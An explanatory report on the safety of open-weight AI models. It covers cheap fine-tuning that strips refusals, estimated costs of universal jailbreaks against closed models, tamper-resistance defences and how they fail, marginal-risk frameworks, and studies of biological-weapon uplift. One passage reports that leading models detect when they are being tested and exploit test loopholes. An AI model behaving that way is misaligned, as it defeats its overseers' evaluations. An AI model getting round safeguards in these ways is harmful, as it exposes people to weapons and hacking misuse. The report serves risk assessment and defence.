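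The cost of removing refusals has stayed low as models have grown. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper, cites a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions, including Anthropic's fellowship programme, published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight model. Their fine-tuning experiment used less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* These figures exclude the experimenters' skill and the expensive hardware needed to run such large models afterwards.

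Some open-weight models have few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Even before fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 declined far fewer requests about weapons than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and hazardous biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

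### Jailbreaks of closed models

Advocates of openness reply that people misuse closed models too, and they are right. A jailbreak is a way of putting requests to a model that gets past its safeguards without altering its weights. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported on several hundred thousand prompts that it had run against leading closed models. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

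| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |

Misusing Grok or Gemini therefore cost less than the figure for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, though the two kinds of cost are only loosely comparable. FAR.AI's figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own software, and it found that expertise could increase the number of working jailbreaks tenfold on some models. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that a model that passes the tests may still be insecure.

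Unlike a developer that has released its weights, a closed developer has a way to recover from a mistake. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known type that other companies already defend against, so xAI and Google could fix their models for all users at once. They can also look for customers who are using the jailbreak and close their accounts. These measures only help if the company makes the effort, and the low prices suggest that some companies had not made enough.

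FAR.AI also argues that attackers will try one model after another until something works, so everyone's security depends on the least protected capable model they can reach. Once someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model and shared the result, nobody can repair it. After that, strong safeguards on Claude or GPT restrict access only to abilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

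*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a different objection. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to break the refusals of a closed model as well as an open-weight one, so restricting open weights would leave the same weakness in every commercial service that offers fine-tuning. This is correct, but a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the examples, add its own and test the result. Qi and colleagues tried some of these defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's checks at the time had stopped none of their hundred harmful examples, but a check based on GPT-4 flagged all of them. Adding a hundred examples of good refusals cut the share of worst-scoring answers from 91.8% to 23.0%.

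Neither defence was reliable. Another ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful, passed every check tested and raised the share of worst-scoring answers to 87.3%. But the fine-tuned model stays on the company's computers, where the company can delete it. The company can also improve its checks for the next customer or stop selling fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist tampering

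Developers who can't control what people do with released weights might still be able to make the weights harder to misuse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TAR that is intended to do this. TAR first gives a model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals or suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model to remove the safeguard, checks how well the safeguard held up, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less effective.

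Making a model resistant is easy if it doesn't have to be useful, since filling it with random numbers would do. The training therefore has two goals. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and L_safety is low if the safeguard still works on that model. E is the average over different attacks. L_ability is low if the unattacked model still does ordinary tasks well, and the two λs set how much each goal counts.

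The choice of L_safety mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it produced huge errors in the first few steps of the attack (a step is one small adjustment to the weights), but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about hazardous questions worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

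Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, far more than the 12 other methods they tested. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and did not consider jailbreaks.

Other researchers soon found the protection weaker than it had looked. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), again with Xiangyu Qi as lead author, re-examined TAR and a similar defence and cautioned against relying on such methods in their current state. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude from it that small differences in fine-tuning settings can be enough to remove a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard. Later researchers who decided not to use TAR reported that it also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated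 abilities.

The problem seems to be general. Casper and colleagues find that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when others test them. Each step usually uses several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. Still, inventors can test only the attacks they think of, so an attacker needs to find just one they missed.

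Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a gap in recent defences. These are designed mainly to block harmful fine-tuning, on the assumption that this is how a model learns harmful behaviour. But the model already has much of the harmful knowledge from pretraining, and a user may be able to draw it out without fine-tuning. On three standard tests, simple and well-known attacks of this kind raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

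Defences are hard to compare because each research group uses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It provides a common set of nine attacks and tests 21 open-weight models against them. Common tests should at least make it harder to publish a defence that works only against the attacks its developers chose.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

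An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents about hazardous biology from a training set and training models from scratch. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

The filter had two stages because carefully reviewing hundreds of millions of documents would have taken too much computing. First, a simple program searched each document for terms common in hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents had too few of these terms to need further review. A small language model then classified each remaining document as hazardous or ordinary biology. This second stage used only 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

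O'Brien and colleagues trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the main training set. For a milder version, they used the same filter for most of the training but in the final phase included flagged documents that the small model had cleared.

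The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. A model could get 46% of these right just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in subjects other than biology did not appear to drop.

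The filtered models also substantially resisted tampering when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on text about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous material.

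Filtering failed as a protection when the model was given a text containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read a text and answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

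How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it may add little, since someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But experts are better than beginners at finding and understanding papers, and a model trained on unfiltered data might likewise do better than a filtered one. If so, filtering would still reduce the help a beginner gets. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

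Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much of a computing barrier. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only relatively harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. A real attacker would need expertise to assemble the dangerous version, although nobody knows how much of it would be enough.

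Filtering also seems to work only for certain dangers. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. A technical fact appears in only a few documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. Being abusive takes no special knowledge, and a model that has never seen abuse may be worse at recognising and avoiding it. Hacking poses another problem, because much of the knowledge needed to attack a computer system is also needed to defend one.

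O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about hazardous biology, in the hope that false knowledge would be even harder to correct than missing knowledge. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the documents still made the models more familiar with biology and so better at guessing.

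These results come from small models without chat training, which were weaker than other open models of their size. They may not carry over to the leading open-weight models, which are hundreds of times larger. A bigger model might piece together a missing fact from harmless documents that the filter let through. Casper and colleagues also mention a test on GPT-OSS in which one version of filtering was ineffective, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

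### Removing an ability after training

A developer who filters training data must decide what to remove before training starts. If tests on the finished model reveal a danger that the filter missed, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Deleting the dangerous ability from the finished model would be much cheaper. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026) looked for a method that a developer could apply after a test had revealed the danger. The method had to withstand deliberate attempts to restore the ability and leave useful related skills intact. The researchers worked with public open-weight models and used recalling facts and running code as harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. None of the methods they tested met all the requirements.

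According to the same paper, no change to the weights can make an ability impossible to recover, because someone with enough computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. A safeguard can only raise the cost of recovery, which depends on the number of training steps an attacker needs, the cost of each step, and the cost of finding suitable training material. Each step costs more for bigger models, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with size. Safeguards could become more effective as models grow if that number also rises, but if it falls, the largest models could be the easiest to restore relative to what they can do.

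Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. Several concern filtering training data, including how to do it across languages and for images, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Others concern testing, since most studies of tampering look only at fine-tuning, even though merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards. They doubt that developers can yet make models resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier, because even thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

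Few developers seem to be trying to build safeguards that survive the release of weights. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, often in only a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, GPT-OSS, against deliberate tampering before release, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some may have done more than they published. But a developer that invests in these safeguards pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use its model.

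## How researchers measure the risk that openness adds

A developer that publishes weights has to assume that some people will use the model without its safeguards. How much harm that adds depends on what those people could already do. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails makes little difference if criminals can already download one that writes them equally well. Researchers call the difference that a release makes its marginal risk:

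marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Marginal risk is the harm expected with a release minus the harm expected without it. The harm expected without it includes what people do with closed models, existing open-weight models, search engines or no AI at all. Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a high-level consensus that evaluators should judge openness by its marginal risk. This is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same world with and without the release.

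### Six steps, with phishing as the example

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security to assess marginal risk in six steps. Twenty-five people wrote the paper, including some from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which publish, host or promote open models. The table applies the six steps to spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors an email to its recipient.

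| Step | What to establish | For spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Low-skilled fraudsters get a model to write the emails |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | Losses to emails that people write by hand or with other tools |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Spam filters and warnings built into email services and operating systems |
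| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | Whether their emails reach or fool more people |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well defenders could respond | Whether filters can adapt, perhaps using AI themselves |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer | Whether writing the emails was ever the expensive part |

Invented figures show how the steps fit together. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 tailored emails a month, filters stop 95% of them, and 2% of the people who receive the rest send money. The gang then has 10 victims a month. With an open-weight model it can send 50,000 emails, which brings it 50 victims. That is 40 more than before, but only 10 more than if the gang could have sent 40,000 emails with a jailbroken closed model. If email companies respond by stopping 98% of the messages, the 50,000 emails bring 20 victims instead of 50.

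Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to score seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse they had found in the literature. For phishing, they chose a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell on how language models could help fraudsters send tailored emails in bulk. They credited Hazell with describing the threat clearly and giving some examples of successful scams. However, he did not estimate how much harm spear phishing does overall, wrote little about how well existing email protections work, and did not address whether open models help anyone get past them. He discussed AI-based defences but did not examine his own assumptions, such as that existing defences would fail.

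Six of the seven studies were incomplete. One on disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running the accounts that spread it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. Another, on biological weapons, did not compare a model's help with the information already on the internet. The complete study, on computer-generated child sexual abuse images, measured how common such images already were, traced most of them to one family of open image models, and examined the possible defences.

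Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society. It doesn't show that the risk is low either, and people interpret the result according to which side they think has the burden of proof. Advocates of openness can point to the lack of demonstrated extra harm, while critics can object that nobody has ruled it out before taking an irreversible step. Evaluations have improved only somewhat since 2024, and Tse and colleagues find that most still do not compare models systematically with the alternatives.

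The group also made its own preliminary assessments of two misuses. It judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make pictures that used to require skill with photo-editing software. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need rechecking. The UK's AISI reported in July 2026 that two closed models from that April had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, and leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only months.

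A developer cannot decide whether to publish a model from the six steps alone. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the steps include no way to weigh the marginal risk against the benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a useful model. They also cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-OSS

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it released GPT-OSS in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They therefore fine-tuned the larger GPT-OSS model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.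 They did not publish the resulting weights.

The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised training material and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much more capable than someone with a few hundred dollars who wants only to remove a model's refusals. The researchers concentrated on biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because models were not close to the threshold for it and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

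OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with access to a computer terminal and browser. They compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI treated the comparison with existing models as more important than it had in earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene once the weights were public.

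| Test | Altered GPT-OSS compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Higher, by a statistically significant margin |
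| Four biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why the researchers did not rely on refusals. OpenAI's released version of GPT-OSS scored zero because it declined every question, while the altered version beat the human experts' benchmark of about 20%. The altered version was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and still scored below the experts, even though the researchers had made training material specifically for that weakness. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help.

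OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of several biology-related datasets in GPT-OSS's original training. This had no visible effect, as GPT-OSS did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained without the same cut. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, and O'Brien and colleagues had much better results when they removed hazardous documents altogether.

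For hacking, the researchers gave the model extra training on 264 practice challenges from student and amateur competitions, then tested it on professional ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. It did not try to use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

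OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model fell short of this level in both fields. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered GPT-OSS. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

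### How far the GPT-OSS results can be trusted

The comparison probably overstates how dangerous GPT-OSS was relative to other open-weight models. The researchers gave GPT-OSS extra training and tools but tested the others mostly unmodified, though an attacker could have improved those too. They may still have underestimated what GPT-OSS could do, because their training material was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had left out. Some results were also uncertain by several percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between the models.

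Most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of steps that might hold an attacker back. A high score does not establish that the model would help a real person do something dangerous. Watching people attempt laboratory work with and without AI is a better way to measure that. The tests may also be too easy to distinguish between the best models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the leading models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of practical know-how.

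The comparison with o3 needs more caution because Wallace and colleagues used a version without refusals for the biology tests. That version represents the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Few attackers would get that much, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and close their accounts. Comparing abilities alone therefore understates the risk a release adds when the closed model is well guarded. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, made a similar point: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." He was discussing GLM-5.2, which came close to the closed models in ability but not in safeguards.

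This matters less for GPT-OSS than it might, because the competing open-weight models had no such controls and had similar biology scores. But those models were also recent. DeepSeek released the version of R1 used in the study in May 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 only the month before GPT-OSS.

### A baseline that rises with each release

Once a developer has published a model, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten developers each publish a model that raises the risk of some harm by 2% compared with the level just before. The total increase is

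1.02¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 5% would have approved all ten. After 35 such releases the risk would have doubled, although no single developer would have done anything that looked significant.

Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the same conclusion, that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even when each release seems acceptable. They advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically and adjust their release thresholds.

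The real total could be smaller than in the illustration, for two reasons. The risks from equally capable models do not add up this way, because a criminal who has one gains little from a second. Defences also improve, and if they cut the risk by 2% after each release, they would cancel the whole increase. But risk may not grow smoothly. If an attack requires several difficult steps and models already help with all but one, a small improvement on the remaining step could raise the risk more than all earlier improvements combined.

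Advocates of open release argue that when an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This is hard to dispute for any single release, but every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others, and whoever publishes first can say that someone else was about to. A limit on absolute risk avoids this problem because it does not change when a rival publishes. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release, alongside stronger safeguards and a more resilient society.

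The objection about rising baselines has less force against OpenAI's decision to release GPT-OSS than against a rule based on marginal risk alone, because OpenAI applied an absolute limit as well as a marginal one. The absolute limit will become harder to keep to. In July 2025, the month before it released GPT-OSS, OpenAI treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models could reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought continued safe releases would then probably require new ways to prevent dangerous fine-tuning and wider investment in society's defences.

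Advocates also dispute that keeping a model closed is the safe alternative. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by letting evaluators compare an open release with a closed one as well as with no release, provided they check how well the closed model's protections work. The results of that check can favour either side, since FAR.AI found some closed models far cheaper to jailbreak than others.

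### Developers as judges of their own releases

OpenAI chose most of the tests for GPT-OSS, ran them, set the threshold and made the decision. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, worked with it on some of the biology tests. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, objects that developers across the industry run safety tests privately against their own standards. It contrasts this with public league tables of models' intelligence and price, which their operators update within hours of a release.

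Many developers publish much less than OpenAI did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked whether 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met four proposed practices, numbered PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

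To estimate the marginal risk of its own model, a careful developer needs to know what an attacker could do with rivals' models after altering them. If the rivals don't publish such results, the developer has to fine-tune every competing model itself, which Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity to do.

Advocates answer that open weights make a developer's claims easier to check. The Microsoft letter argues that a broad community can examine open models, find weaknesses and build safeguards, and Tse and colleagues add that some of this work requires direct access to the weights. An outside laboratory with enough money could repeat OpenAI's experiment on GPT-OSS, but not on o3. Such access helps researchers learn about models in general. But if outsiders find after the release that the developer underestimated the danger, the developer can no longer take the weights back.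 Independent testers would need access before the release to affect the decision.

### Matching the tests to the model

Paskov and colleagues argue that open-weight models need evaluations in proportion to their particular risks, because developers designed most existing practices for closed models and those practices miss the risks of publishing weights. For example, spending a million dollars trying to make a model dangerous would be excessive for a small model that only summarises emails.

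*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes a way to choose how demanding an evaluation should be. Evaluators first set a minimum level of effectiveness and discard any test below it. They also discard a test if another would be equally effective with less effort. They then choose the remaining test whose effectiveness best justifies its burden. They can start with a test that takes little effort and move to longer, more realistic ones if the result is unclear or suggests a higher risk. They stop when they are confident enough in the estimate. It is still an open problem how to value the information from a test and weigh it against the burden.

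Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. One that matches them should go through standardised tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest a model whenever they change its training data, tools or form of release.

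This saves effort but brings back the problem of the rising baseline. As the best closed models improve, the open-weight models that count as "well below" them will become more capable too. A model that would have needed an outside audit in 2025 could qualify for a simplified evaluation a few years later without being any less dangerous. The scale therefore works only if it is combined with a fixed limit.

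The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Tse and colleagues, identifies threat modelling and risk taxonomies as the most established ways of finding risks. Threat modelling means working out who might cause a harm and how, as in the first of Kapoor and colleagues' steps. A risk taxonomy is a structured list of possible harms. The report accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. It also warns that testing before release has become harder, because leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could underestimate the abilities of a model that behaves differently during testing.

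### Four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues base the limit for release on more than what a model can do. They recommend judging four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a particular harm possible once the safeguards are gone.
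- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues use the result to sort models into three zones, which determine whether and how a developer should publish them.

Publishing the weights changes the first two dimensions even if the model stays the same. The developer no longer knows where people will use the model, and every kind of user gets access at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. These groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.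 Like Wallace and colleagues, Tse and colleagues therefore measure capability by what the best-resourced group could get out of the weights. They conclude that an ability that is acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one.

In the phishing example, the environment is a fraudster's own computer, where nobody supervises the model. The threat comes from people with little skill, because they can download a version that somebody else has altered. The capability is writing persuasive, tailored emails. Resilience depends on email filters, on banks that question unusual payments, and on how well people recognise a scam. A model that is too dangerous where protections are weak might be acceptable where they are strong. A model could also become acceptable later, for example after companies that make DNA to order start screening every order for dangerous sequences. Open-weight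 models can improve resilience by giving defenders better tools, though Tse and colleagues say this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers' abilities.

Much of what Tse and colleagues propose overlaps with the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, who also consider the attacker, existing defences and possible new ones. Tse and colleagues mainly add a limit on how much risk society should accept. But they leave that limit to an overall judgement and give no scale for combining the dimensions, so two assessors could agree on a model's test results and still disagree on whether to publish it. A developer eager to release could also overestimate society's resilience, which is harder to test than the model. And published weights can be downloaded anywhere, so a developer that relies on one country's strong defences also exposes people in countries that lack them.

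## Biological weapons

The fear that an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon rests on three assumptions: the model gives a novice knowledge that used to take years of training, the novice can use that knowledge to make a dangerous agent in a laboratory, and nobody refuses or notices the requests because the model runs on a private computer. In *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for people who work in policy, Kim (2026) emphasizes the third assumption and adds that someone with a private copy can train it further on specialist literature.

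Researchers have mostly tested the links one at a time.

| Link | What has to be true | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A model gives novices information or plans they could not get as easily elsewhere | Planning exercises, written tests, tasks on a computer |
| Laboratory work | Novices can carry out what the model tells them | Trials in which novices work in a real laboratory |
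| Secrecy | The model helps, and nobody sees it | Counts of how often models refuse |

There is now strong evidence that language models can help people acquire the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, but only weak evidence that they help with the laboratory work. Publishing a model's weights almost automatically lets people use it in secret, but how much that matters depends on how much the model helps with knowledge and laboratory work.

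### Two early planning exercises

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described an exercise in which 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, played terrorists who stated their intentions openly. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not spread.

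Participants questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Meta's own version almost always refused to help, while a version fine-tuned for about $200 to remove its refusals nearly always tried. No participant collected all the information needed, though one came very close. The researchers found that the fine-tuned model could supply all of it within an hour to a user who recognised its mistakes. They had also trained this model on virology papers, but that made no appreciable difference.

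The exercise had no control group that used only the internet, so it shows that fine-tuning removes refusals, but not that the altered model helped anyone get further than a search engine would have. Gopal and colleagues respond that they never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argue that models make it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This is plausible, but without a control group the exercise could not measure how much easier the model made it.

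RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Most or all of the teams had three members, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. The two kinds of team produced plans of similar viability (p = 0.64, meaning a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time even if the models had no effect). RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

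With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a moderate effect. The models also had their safeguards in place, and refusals hindered some teams, which would not happen with an open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either result as conclusive. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because current models contain far more biological knowledge.

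### Tests of expert knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people and models can fix problems in specialised laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that had helped OpenAI test GPT-OSS, examined a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge.

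Models can also do some of the computer work that biology requires. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests software agents on designing DNA fragments, evading DNA order screening, and programming a laboratory robot. The leading agents matched or exceeded experts. In a real laboratory, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

A novice may not know what to ask such a model or when to distrust it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten, from fields such as philosophy and English, alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, used one or the other throughout.

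Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's main figure, a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, so it somewhat overstates the rise in accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%. Models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could.

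The models gave no advantage on one set of tasks, a virology design exercise in which participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding and interpreting the literature. These scores are less reliable than the other results because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

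### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) describes a small trial that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten of its own employees. None had worked in a biology laboratory, and their task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A gap at least this large in ChatGPT's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the paper's totals after a second attempt do not add up. The trial showed that such experiments are feasible, but it provides little evidence of the size of any effect.

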